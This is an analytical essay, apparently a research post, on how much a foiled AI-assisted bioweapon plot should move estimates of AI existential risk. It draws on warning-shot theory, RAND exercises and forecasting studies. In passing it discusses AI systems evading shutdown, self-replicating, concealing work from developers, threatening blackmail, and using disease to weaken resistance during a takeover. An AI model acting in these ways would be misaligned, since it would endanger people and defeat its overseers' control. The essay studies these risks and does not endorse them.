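| Evidence that someone without advanced biological expertise used AI to overcome laboratory problems that previously needed an expert's judgment | Independent evaluators test AI models before release, so that the public does not have to rely on voluntary disclosures |
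| An order for a worrying AI-generated genetic sequence, or its use in an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems |
| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous biological work requires | Wider screening wherever a digital design can become a physical one, such as at companies that make DNA to order |

Panjabi deliberately leaves out the case in which an AI system answers a dangerous question. When Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse, he expected most readers to conclude either that AI had made biological weapons frighteningly accessible or that the safeguards had worked. He thinks both groups miss the useful question of what the AI could and could not help each person do.

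The triggers are well chosen, but they are paired with actions more loosely than in 2023. Emergency rooms were already counting patients then, so the team could see whether the trigger had been met, and the action was a separate, expensive step. In the new list, some of the actions are also the means of detecting the trigger. Without tracing tools, for example, a DNA manufacturer might be unable to tell that an AI system had generated the sequence in an order, so waiting for the first such order before building the tools would make little sense. Panjabi would probably agree, since he complains that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening has not moved since January. His third trigger also needs a number, because "substantially" leaves room for the kind of argument that a trigger should prevent.

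### Why a test may not satisfy someone who wants an event

Nobody who takes part in a capability test is trying to kill anyone, so a skeptic who asked for a foiled attack as evidence can fairly object that a high score shows only a model's knowledge, or what a person can do in a laboratory with its help.

A change in ability can greatly increase the danger even if intent stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 people have the skill to carry out a catastrophic attack and that one in a million of them would use it. The expected number of attackers is 0.03. If AI extends the skill to 3 million people, the expected number rises to 3, although nobody has become more malicious. A test that measured only skill, not intent, would have detected this hundredfold increase.

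However, if only one person in a billion would use the skill, the same hundredfold increase raises the expected number from 0.00003 to 0.003, which is still close to zero. We cannot learn what share of people would use the skill by testing the model, but the record of past plots and attacks gives at least a rough idea. Karnofsky says that the few people who model such threats often start from this record and ask how much more often similar events would happen if more people were able to cause them. So the doubter is right that capability tests alone cannot establish the size of the risk.

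Tests have one clear advantage over plots because they can include a control group. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI adds little to what the internet already offers. A foiled plot would hardly settle whether they are right, since nobody could rerun it without the AI. An experiment that gives one group the model and the other only the internet addresses that question directly.

A different objection comes from people who do worry about AI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes biological misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that run on a company's own servers, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the company can then withdraw the model. This is the same as the fraud argument, and it has some force for clumsy or failed attempts. But nobody can withdraw a stolen or freely downloadable model, and withdrawing a model would not stop an outbreak that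 had already begun.

Acting on a capability threshold also makes it harder to prove afterwards that the threshold was in the right place. If a company finds that its model is dangerous, adds safeguards, and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or there may never have been much danger. Someone who accepts only attacks as evidence of danger will see none in either case. All successful prevention has this drawback, and it would be perverse to remove the safeguards to get better evidence.

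Some doubters accept evidence of capability. Smith, for example, raised his estimate about tenfold, largely because of what AI agents had become able to do. For doubters who don't accept such evidence, Panjabi's second trigger, an order for a dangerous sequence, may be the best compromise available. Such an order is a real person's action, and it can be discovered before anyone has built a weapon. Investigators would still have to find out who placed it and why, because legitimate researchers also work with dangerous organisms.

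## The case against relying on a bioweapon close call

Some of the people most worried about AI think it is a mistake to wait for a foiled biological attack, even if one would change a doubter's mind. Their practical objection is that the event may come too late to help, or that governments may respond to it in the wrong way. They also object that a terrorist's use of AI may be very weak evidence about whether AI could end humanity. Either objection could be right without the other, since a foiled plot might be excellent evidence that arrives too late to act on, or might provoke a strong political reaction while showing almost nothing about the risk of extinction.

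### Eight conditions for a useful warning shot

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for an event to bring about effective action against superintelligence. It applies them to several kinds of event, starting with a pandemic that someone caused with the help of AI.

| Condition | What it requires | The essay's view of an AI-caused pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what we know now | Plausible, because AI already widens the group of people who could attempt it and safeguards are imperfect |
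| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | Doubtful, because a severe pandemic could overwhelm governments without slowing AI development much |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Met |
| Sudden | It happens too quickly for people to get used to it | Met |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people it has to persuade | Met |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not that is true | Doubtful, because even the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute |
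| Backlash | It makes people hostile to further AI development | Doubtful, because AI would probably help with the medical response |
| Response availability | Somebody has a suitable policy ready | Not assessed, because this depends little on the particular event |

The essay concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response, and that policymakers should therefore act now.

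These eight conditions predict a political reaction rather than measure evidence. An event that people wrongly blamed on AI could meet all of them. A well-documented plot that convinced every specialist but didn't interest the public would fail several, though it ought to satisfy a doubter who had promised to change their mind after a close call. The backlash condition also assumes that the goal is to restrain AI. According to the essay, an event has less value as a warning if society responds by becoming more resilient instead. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to invest in resilience, would call that the right response.

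A foiled plot would also differ from a pandemic as a warning shot. The essay lists foiled biological misuse among other possible warning shots but doesn't analyse it. Timing would be less of a problem, since governments would not be busy with a disaster. Attribution would probably be easier too, because the police might have a suspect to question and a computer to examine.

However, the plot would make much less of an impression. The essay compares two kinds of cyberattack carried out without AI agents. In 2015, attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which was technically impressive but made little impression on people outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, did not reach the pipeline's control systems, but it led to petrol shortages and panic buying, so far more people noticed it. A foiled biological plot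 would cause no shortages or deaths, and it would not be very surprising after years of warnings and Anthropic's disclosures of misuse.

People might also disagree about whether the plot was real. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises the problem that algorithms now show political groups different versions of events. A plot that the public knows only from official statements is much easier to dismiss than a crowded hospital.

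### Building stronger AI in response

On the *If Anyone Builds It* page about warning shots, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how a biological disaster could make things worse by speeding up work on the technology they fear most. If a terrorist used AI to create a weapon that killed a large part of the population, AI companies might say that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must now hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies might say that the model was too stupid to notice, so the solution is a more intelligent one.

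Yudkowsky and Soares think a hostile superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to stop it. They therefore expect that any disaster humanity can learn from will almost certainly involve a much weaker system, and that people will be tempted to blame that system's particular weaknesses. They add that danger need not grow in proportion to intelligence, and that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

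They also doubt that AI companies would learn the right technical lesson from a close call. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers cannot trace bad behaviour to its source in this way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

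Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their prediction may be too cynical, and they give a historical counterexample. After the attacks of September 11, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to do so and now had an excuse. Politicians who were already worried about superintelligence might similarly use a smaller AI disaster to ban it. This is a good argument for having a policy ready, but it should make a doubter uneasy, because the event used to justify such a ban would provide little evidence for it.

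The argument for building stronger AI after a biological scare has some merit, because AI could help develop vaccines and detect outbreaks. But *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that nobody can create an extinction-level pathogen today because the science is not advanced enough. AI speeds up biology as a whole, so it would bring the missing knowledge closer even if every model refused to help an attacker. If AI compressed a century of biology into ten years, governments would have a tenth of the time to prepare. An AI could rule out the danger completely only by controlling what all scientists do, and then humanity would have lost control of its future anyway.

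Commenters on the essay object that AI could speed up defences too. One points to computer security, where defenders who get a powerful model slightly before attackers do can use it to find and fix flaws. Another replies that biology is harder to defend than software, and a third suggests steering AI towards monitoring and defence instead of just accelerating or stopping it. The essay makes a good case that stronger AI would not automatically reduce biological risk, but it does not show that defences must fall behind. After a close call, governments should ask whether a company that promises "pandemic-defence AI" means a specialised tool or its next general model.

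The RAND Corporation, a research institute, has gathered some evidence about how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises it ran with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Their other recommendations depended on their answers to a few underlying questions, such as whether restricting AI models is more useful than focusing on particular threat actors.

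This looks more like an ordinary security response than a rush towards superintelligence, though it isn't the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want either. The exercises probably made the decision easier than it would be in reality, because participants knew from the scenario that AI had generated the virus.

### Why a late signal can still be useful

*Preparing for a warning shot* gives a reason to value incidents even if they come late. After an incident, advocates can ask governments to respond to a failure that has already happened. The paper suggests that mandatory oversight, restrictions on deployment and even pauses may be open to discussion only then. This is close to Smith's view that institutions act only after a small disaster.

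People's reactions to a close call would still depend a good deal on how well they had been prepared. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes its writer's reaction to seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation. The writer knew enough linguistics and computer science to conclude at once that AI above the human level was likely within their lifetime, and within months left a job in another field and founded the campaign group PauseAI US. Millions of people saw the same chatbot and did not draw that conclusion. The essay advises explaining the risk beforehand, so that people understand a disaster if one happens.

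A comment on that essay quotes a sharper criticism by the writer Gwern, who says that a "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw about an event, not something they observe. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot has therefore promised only to worry once something convinces them. Gwern expects early failures to look amateurish and even funny, like a small child threatening to kill someone, so people will laugh at them and move on.

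A doubter who describes the event in advance avoids the circularity, but the point about amateurishness is still serious. The plotters whom the police catch may well be the incompetent ones. If the plan was hopeless, the doubter can say it was never a close call, while others say a better plotter would have succeeded. The doubter should therefore decide beforehand how close to success a plot has to come to count.

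The practical objection is strong against a government that refuses to take any precautions until a plot comes to light, but much weaker against a person who supports precautions now and lets only their belief about existential risk depend on such a plot.

### Whether an engineered pandemic could end humanity

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one from natural pandemics. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, finds little support for either number in Ord's arguments.

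History gives some reason to think that humanity would survive a bioweapon attack, as it survived the Black Death. Thorstad reports that the fossil record contains one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat that lived only on Christmas Island. A thousand-page study for the US government on the risks of research with dangerous viruses did not mention existential risk. The worst outcome it modelled was 80 million deaths, which would be one of the worst disasters in history but would kill only about 1 per cent of humanity.

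Thorstad is also unimpressed by the record of deliberate programmes. Ord emphasises that the Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons, but Thorstad quotes an expert who concluded that, as far as anyone knows, those scientists never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even one battle.

Readers of Thorstad's post made two good objections. He writes that nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to include an existential catastrophe, but the relevant comparison is with 10,000 different pandemics, some of them far more lethal. Also, Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 covers the period to 2100, and the limits of amateur biology in 2023 are weak evidence of what people will be able to do in 2085. Thorstad shows quite convincingly that Ord has not justified his estimate, and the historical evidence does favour a lower one, but the true figure isn't necessarily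 tiny.

Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, describes an attempt to work out whether AI could kill every human. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team still thought a pandemic could plausibly cause extinction, but judged that this could not happen by accident and would be immensely difficult to bring about, chiefly because some communities would isolate themselves.

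Vermeer's team considered only extinction, not permanent collapse, and nobody knows whether 800,000 scattered survivors would rebuild a civilisation. Ord thinks most of the existential risk from natural pandemics comes from permanent collapse.

How much a foiled plot should raise someone's estimate of existential risk depends on how likely they think a catastrophic engineered pandemic is to end in extinction or permanent collapse. Suppose they put that chance at 1 in 1,000. Even if a foiled plot made them certain that one such pandemic was coming, they would put the existential risk from it at just 0.1 per cent. Before choosing a foiled attack as a threshold, this person should ask whether a successful attack would change their mind, and choose a different event if it would not.

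Forecasts of biological harm have the same limitation. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports how likely 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters thought a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several capabilities, such as matching top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, the higher rate would raise the chance of at least one such epidemic from about 3 per cent to about 14 per cent. That increase is frightening, but 100,000 deaths is roughly one person in 80,000 worldwide.

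Other sceptics doubt that AI will help anyone carry out a serious biological attack. The defence analyst Al Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, argues that AI can supply information but large practical obstacles would remain. He thinks an angry loner would find it much easier to buy a gun, and he challenges people who warn of AI-assisted bioterrorism to name a terrorist group that intends it. He would rather spend money on preparing for natural pandemics, which he considers far more probable.

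Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute part of this view. They argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and hard to write down. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed for a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can overcome some technical obstacles, but it is only indirect evidence about biology.

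A foiled plot would be a much better test of Mauroni's view than of Thorstad's. If the plotters had a workable plan and AI had helped them overcome a real obstacle, Mauroni would have the named group he asks for and evidence that the obstacles were lower than he thought. Thorstad could accept this and still doubt that the attack would have threatened humanity's survival.

The strength of the evidence from a close call would also depend on the type of weapon. Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that AI companies concentrate on a lone attacker with a virus and neglect chemical weapons and diseases that do not spread from person to person. Those weapons could kill many people and deserve more attention, but a foiled plot to use one would be almost no evidence about extinction, since the harm would not keep spreading.

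### Disease as a step towards taking control

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, argues that RAND set the wrong threshold. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, points out that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. By this count, killing about 0.01 per cent of the population was enough to force a surrender. An AI that had taken control of humanity could later cause extinction by any method and at any speed.

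The Dutch figure is a poor guide to how many deaths a takeover would require, because a German army had already invaded and was threatening to bomb other cities. Even so, an AI system could use a disease to weaken resistance without infecting every isolated community. Evidence that pandemics do not cause extinction is therefore less reassuring about a hostile AI than about a terrorist.

A foiled human plot is weak evidence about whether a hostile AI could take over. It might show that biological weapons had become easier to obtain, which would also help such an AI. But an AI powerful enough to take over would have other methods available, so the more important uncertainty is whether it would try.

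### Obedient AI and uncontrolled AI

A catastrophe through misuse seems to require an AI that does what its user wants. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task. They call an AI aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned AGI might seek power for its own ends, because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, who might be malicious.

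Reducing the risk of misaligned AI can increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment methods plausibly do this, because they make AI more useful to the people who operate it. A terrorist cannot rely on an AI system that ignores instructions. A foiled plot in which the AI followed every instruction could therefore be mild evidence that people can control such systems, even though the person in control intended harm.

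Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the goal of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after human society collapsed. In a human plot, the plotter supplies the goal and is already willing to help, and the AI doesn't have to survive without people. Investigators might learn something about the AI's control over physical systems, but even there a person would probably have done the practical work.

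*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction less clear by defining control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose this ability by degrees, and AI can cause the loss through disruption, without gaining control itself. By this definition, an AI-assisted pandemic that closed schools and emptied shops would be a loss of control, even if the AI had obeyed its user.

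This is a reasonable way to describe what people would lose in a pandemic, but a natural pandemic would close the same schools, so the description doesn't make misuse evidence that AI systems disobey.

### Safeguards, forecasts and institutions

A close call could still provide evidence about loss of control if investigators looked at how the plotter got help. The case would be informative if the plotter had tricked a model trained to refuse, because the model would have helped its user against its developer's intentions, and training would have failed to make it follow an important rule when someone tried to get around it. A developer who cannot make a model reliably refuse to help with mass murder should be less confident about making a more capable one reliably accept correction. If the plotter had instead downloaded a model with no safeguards, its obedience would not be evidence about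 whether developers can control their systems.

That inference has limits, because a model can be tricked without pursuing a goal of its own. The evidence would be much stronger if the model had gone beyond the plotter's requests or concealed the work from its developer, but even then it might be hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, though nobody had intended it to, and says it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow more harmful behaviour.

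A foiled plot might also show that forecasts of AI's capabilities were right, which would be only indirect evidence about loss of control. If forecasters had correctly predicted when AI would gain dangerous biological skills, their predictions about other skills would deserve more trust. But an AI system that can explain biology to an amateur may still be bad at evading supervision, and a plot would not show whether the system was inclined to try. Capability tests can also check most of these forecasts before any plot occurs.

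We could learn more from the speed of the official response. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop in which people sense what is happening, decide what to do and then intervene. After a close call, investigators could work out how long each step took. But a delay in sensing might have little relevance to loss of control, since the signs of a biological plot, such as suspicious orders, differ from the signs that an AI system has escaped supervision.

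A delay in deciding how to respond to a bioweapon plot would be more worrying, because many of the same officials would have to respond to an AI attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. If the real council took weeks to agree on a response to a small group's plot, it would probably be too slow for AI agents that could act within minutes. A quick response to the plot would be less reassuring, since human plotters need time to work and the police can arrest them.

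## How far a close call should move an estimate of existential risk

A foiled biological plot could be evidence about existential risk and still justify only a small change in someone's estimate. How much the estimate should change depends on what the person believed beforehand, and on how much more likely they think such a plot would be if AI does threaten humanity than if it doesn't. Hardly anyone writes these numbers down, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has persuaded some sceptics, biologists and worried AI researchers to try.

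None of the questions here is about a foiled attack. The closest are about disasters that actually happen, or technologies that would make one possible. A plot that harmed nobody would presumably be weaker evidence than a disaster of the same kind.

### What would move sceptics and worried experts

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes one that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of short-term predictions. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

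The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. At the start, the median estimate was 0.1 per cent among sceptics and 25 per cent among concerned participants. Eight weeks later the medians had moved only to 0.12 and 20 per cent, although the median sceptic had put in 80 hours of work and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk, rather than because of the discussions.

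The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and their estimate of existential risk if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the estimate if it did not happen, using the rule that the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by probability, must equal the prior.

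They ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. A shocking event scores badly if it almost certainly won't happen, and a likely event scores badly if it would change nothing. For a candidate event C and an existential catastrophe U, the formula is

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × D(P(U given not-C), P(U))

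where D measures how far the new estimate is from the old one:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The result is easiest to read as a share of what the person would learn from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe happens. In one of the study's examples, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate would rise to 28 per cent if it did and fall to 15.7 per cent if it did not. The answer to this question would give her only about 2 per cent of what she would learn from knowing whether the catastrophe happens. It would still have been one of the concerned group's better questions.

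The most valuable question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics most wanted to know whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more, and the concerned group whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. These questions are sensible, because a change of mind among people you trust suggests that something important has come to light. But they don't help a doubter name an event, because somebody has to react to the event itself.

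The sceptics' next best question, "progress in lethal technologies", is closer to bioweapons. It was whether, by 2030, a panel of the 20 most accurate superforecasters would put at least a 90 per cent chance on a technology capable of causing human extinction existing by 2100. The median sceptic's estimate of existential risk was 0.75 per cent if this happened and 0.19 per cent if not. The concerned group's median was 25 per cent either way.

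This difference makes sense given what the groups believed. Many sceptics thought extinction unlikely because killing everyone is so hard, which is also a large part of Thorstad's and Vermeer's reasoning. News that it was becoming easier would remove one of their main reasons for doubt. Someone who expects a hostile superintelligence to find a method anyway would learn much less from it.

### Disasters as evidence

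Two of the questions were about disasters that AI causes. "Warning shot" here means something much worse than a close call.

- **Warning shot:** by 2030, an AI system causes more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within a three-day period.
- **Escalating warning shots:** by 2030, AI causes an event, or a series of related events, that kills at least 10,000 people or does at least $1 billion of damage within three days. Within three years of that, AI also causes one that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $10 billion of damage within three days.

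Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these questions, and later about an hour on a second version of the escalating one. Under a clarification to the second version, a terrorist's attack would count if AI had enabled a much more dangerous bioweapon than the terrorist could otherwise have obtained. Drone attacks in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence could have happened without AI. More than 80 per cent of a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, would have to agree that the event could not have reached the required scale without AI developments since 2022.

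A foiled plot would meet neither definition, since it would kill nobody and probably do little damage.

The table shows the median answers, with two other questions for comparison. One was whether AI would change or heavily influence the result of a democratic election without any human intending it. The other was whether at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks would rely on AI, and a security breach would also kill or injure at least 100 people.

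| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Sceptics: risk if not | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Concerned: risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in lethal technologies | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Warning shot | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% | 17% | 32% | 22% |
| Escalating warning shots (ten minutes) | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% | 9% | 37% | 23% |
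| Escalating warning shots (one hour) | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% | 5% | 17% | 23% |
| AI sways an election by itself | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 2% | 20% | 21% |
| Serious AI-assisted cyberattacks | 10% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 20% | 21% | 21% |

An AI disaster that killed 10,000 people would raise the median sceptic's estimate of existential risk to 0.25 per cent, or 1 in 400. The gap between the sceptical and concerned groups would widen from about 25 percentage points to about 32, although the concerned estimate would fall from 250 times the sceptical one to 128 times. Such a disaster could therefore make both groups more worried and still leave them far from agreement.

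The sceptics seem to care a good deal about whether the AI acted by itself. An election that AI swung on its own initiative would raise their estimate tenfold, even if nobody died, while cyberattacks in which people used AI would barely change it. This is partly because they thought the election scenario much less likely, and surprising events tend to justify larger changes. But the answers also fit the argument that human misuse reveals little about what AI systems are inclined to do.

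The two versions of the escalating question produced very different answers. The median sceptic's estimate following two disasters was four times as high after an hour's thought as after ten minutes. The concerned group's estimate fell from 37 per cent to 17, which was lower than their estimate if no disasters happened. Perhaps they expected two disasters to frighten governments into acting, as one concerned participant suggested about a different alarming discovery. The clarification may also have changed what people imagined. Either way, a doubter who names an event off the top of their head should not put much trust in the estimate they attach to it.

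### The best shared crux

An event can change two people's estimates without bringing them closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated the value of discrimination, which is how much two people can expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer to a question. It is negative if they should expect to disagree more. The calculation compares their estimates after each possible answer, then weights the results by a blend of their forecasts of the event.

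The best shared crux that 22 people found in two months was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, initially put the existential risk from AI at 0.2 per cent and Yael put it at 22.9, a gap of 22.7 points. If testers found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 per cent and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they did not, Yael's would fall to 19.4 per cent and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Both thought a negative result more likely, so on average they could expect a gap of 21 to 22 points, about 5 per cent smaller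 than at the start.

Most of that convergence would come from nothing happening. The same may be true of biological close calls. Several quiet years with good monitoring might bring the two sides closer together than a foiled plot would, but only if the worried side had expected a plot in those years.

### One update worked through

The sceptics' answers about a single warning shot can be converted into a likelihood ratio. If a person puts existential risk at 0.1 per cent, thinks a warning shot is 3 per cent likely, and would raise their risk estimate to 0.25 per cent if it happened, their odds would go from 1:999 to 1:399. Dividing the new odds by the old gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

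In a million imagined futures, AI causes an existential catastrophe in 1,000 and a warning shot happens in 30,000. For the estimate after a warning shot to be 0.25 per cent, 75 of those 30,000 must end in catastrophe. So the person expects a warning shot in 7.5 per cent of the catastrophic futures and in just under 3 per cent of the others.

If no warning shot happens, 925 of the remaining 970,000 futures are catastrophic. The estimate barely falls, from 0.1 per cent to about 0.095 per cent.

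A ratio of 2.5 is a judgment, and a sceptic could reasonably choose a higher one. If they thought half of all AI catastrophes would follow a visible disaster by 2030, and kept the chance of such a disaster in a safe future at 3 per cent, the ratio would be nearly 17. Seeing the disaster would then raise their estimate of existential risk only to about 1.6 per cent. Reaching 10 per cent would take a ratio of 111, which would require fewer than 1 in 100 safe futures to contain the disaster, even if every catastrophic future did.

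A foiled biological plot is unlikely to meet that standard. It requires only a malicious person, a capable AI model and competent police, which could easily occur together even if humanity is never in danger of extinction. The ratio could be higher if the plot revealed something more surprising, such as an AI system that had concealed the plan from its developer.

The figures in this example are group medians, so they need not describe any actual person's beliefs. For instance, the sceptics' median answers about lethal technologies were a 20 per cent chance of 0.75 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of 0.19 per cent. These average out to 0.3 per cent, three times the group's median starting estimate, so no individual could consistently hold all of those numbers. Calculated from the medians, the question about the single warning shot was worth about 0.3 per cent of the crystal ball, but the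 median of the sceptics' individual scores was only 0.01 per cent. The typical sceptic therefore expected to learn far less from the answer than this example implies.

### What a sceptic cannot coherently expect

People with very low estimates of existential risk cannot consistently expect to raise them by a large factor. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent would contradict themselves if they saw more than a 10 per cent chance of later moving above 1 per cent.

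Someone who puts the existential risk at 0.1 per cent can have at most a 10 per cent chance of later raising that estimate to 1 per cent, because their present estimate has to equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by probability. A 20 per cent chance of reaching 1 per cent would alone contribute 0.2 per cent to the average, double their present estimate. A 10 per cent chance contributes exactly 0.1 per cent, so their estimate would have to fall to zero in every other future. If it settled at 0.05 per cent in the others, the chance of reaching 1 per cent could be no more than about 5 per cent.

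The limit covers their whole future, however many events they live through. If they stop revising as soon as their estimate reaches 1 per cent, their final estimate, averaged over every future they consider possible, must still equal their starting estimate of 0.1 per cent. Their estimate can therefore reach 1 per cent in at most a tenth of those futures.

For a single event, this gives a simple test:

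highest coherent estimate after the event = present estimate ÷ probability of the event

Suppose a doubter puts existential risk at 0.1 per cent, thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a foiled AI-assisted plot in the next few years, and says such a plot would raise their estimate to 10 per cent. The highest estimate they can coherently reach after the plot is 0.5 per cent. If they really would move to 10 per cent, their present estimate should be at least 2 per cent. They have to change one of the three numbers, and it would be useful to find out which before a plot happens.

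Large changes of mind are still possible. Smith's estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation rose from perhaps 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. A coherent person at 1 per cent could have given that rise at most a 10 per cent chance beforehand, but events with a 10 per cent chance happen often. That limit also assumes an ideal reasoner who has already seen what follows from everything they know, and Smith changed his mind partly because he noticed an argument he had overlooked.

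### When a lethal pathogen becomes feasible

The institute's other study of cruxes, *Conditional Trees* (2024), included a question explicitly about biology. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the events they would expect on the way to extinction by AI. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, then asked eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 concerned experts to rate a selection. Extinction meant the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

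"Extinction-level pathogens feasible" required two judgements by 2030 from a panel of experts in virology and synthetic biology. At least 60 per cent had to say that someone could already create a pathogen that could threaten human extinction, or probably could within 70 years. At least 30 per cent had to say that doing so would probably cost less than $5 million within the same period. Both conditions could be met without anyone having attempted anything, so this is closer to a capability threshold than to a close call.

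The sceptical superforecasters thought a positive answer 39 per cent likely, and on average it would multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 1.9. The worried experts thought it 25 per cent likely, and it would instead lower their estimates by a fifth.

The experts' fall is hard to interpret. Only five answered the question, so one or two unusual answers could account for it. The fall could also be reasonable, because someone might think that cheap, extremely lethal pathogens made it more likely that people would cause a catastrophe before AI could. The superforecasters' rise is a little more reliable, because McCaslin and colleagues found that the superforecasters agreed about the value of this question more than about any other due by 2030. However, all eight superforecasters had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so the two studies are not independent evidence about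 sceptics.

A person with exactly the superforecasters' average figures would also have to cut their estimate of existential risk by more than half if the panel did not agree that such pathogens were feasible. A sceptic who chose this threshold would therefore commit to a real change of belief whether or not the panel agreed, unlike one who waited for something they thought almost impossible.

### Several warnings together

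A foiled plot would not arrive in isolation, and people might reasonably be more worried by several bad signs than by any one of them. McCaslin and colleagues tested this with four events:

- Experts agree that extinction-level pathogens are feasible, as described above.
- AI systems shut many people out of some important part of life, such as their bank accounts, voting or travel, by 2030.
- AI systems cause more than a million deaths that no human intended by 2050, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat.
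- Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system by 2050 because it has sought power, for example by acquiring resources or interfering with infrastructure.

Seven superforecasters estimated the risk for all sixteen combinations of the four events happening or not. Their average estimate of extinction risk, without assuming any outcome, was 0.94 per cent. It would rise to 6.21 per cent if the pathogens became feasible and AI also caused the million deaths, a combination they gave a probability of 2.82 per cent. If all four events happened, the estimate would rise to about 10 per cent, 10.7 times its starting value. If none did, it would fall to 0.3 times its starting value.

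Even the worst combination would leave these sceptics below the concerned experts' starting average of about 17 per cent. The change would still be enormous, and few people would call a 10 per cent chance of extinction a sceptical estimate.

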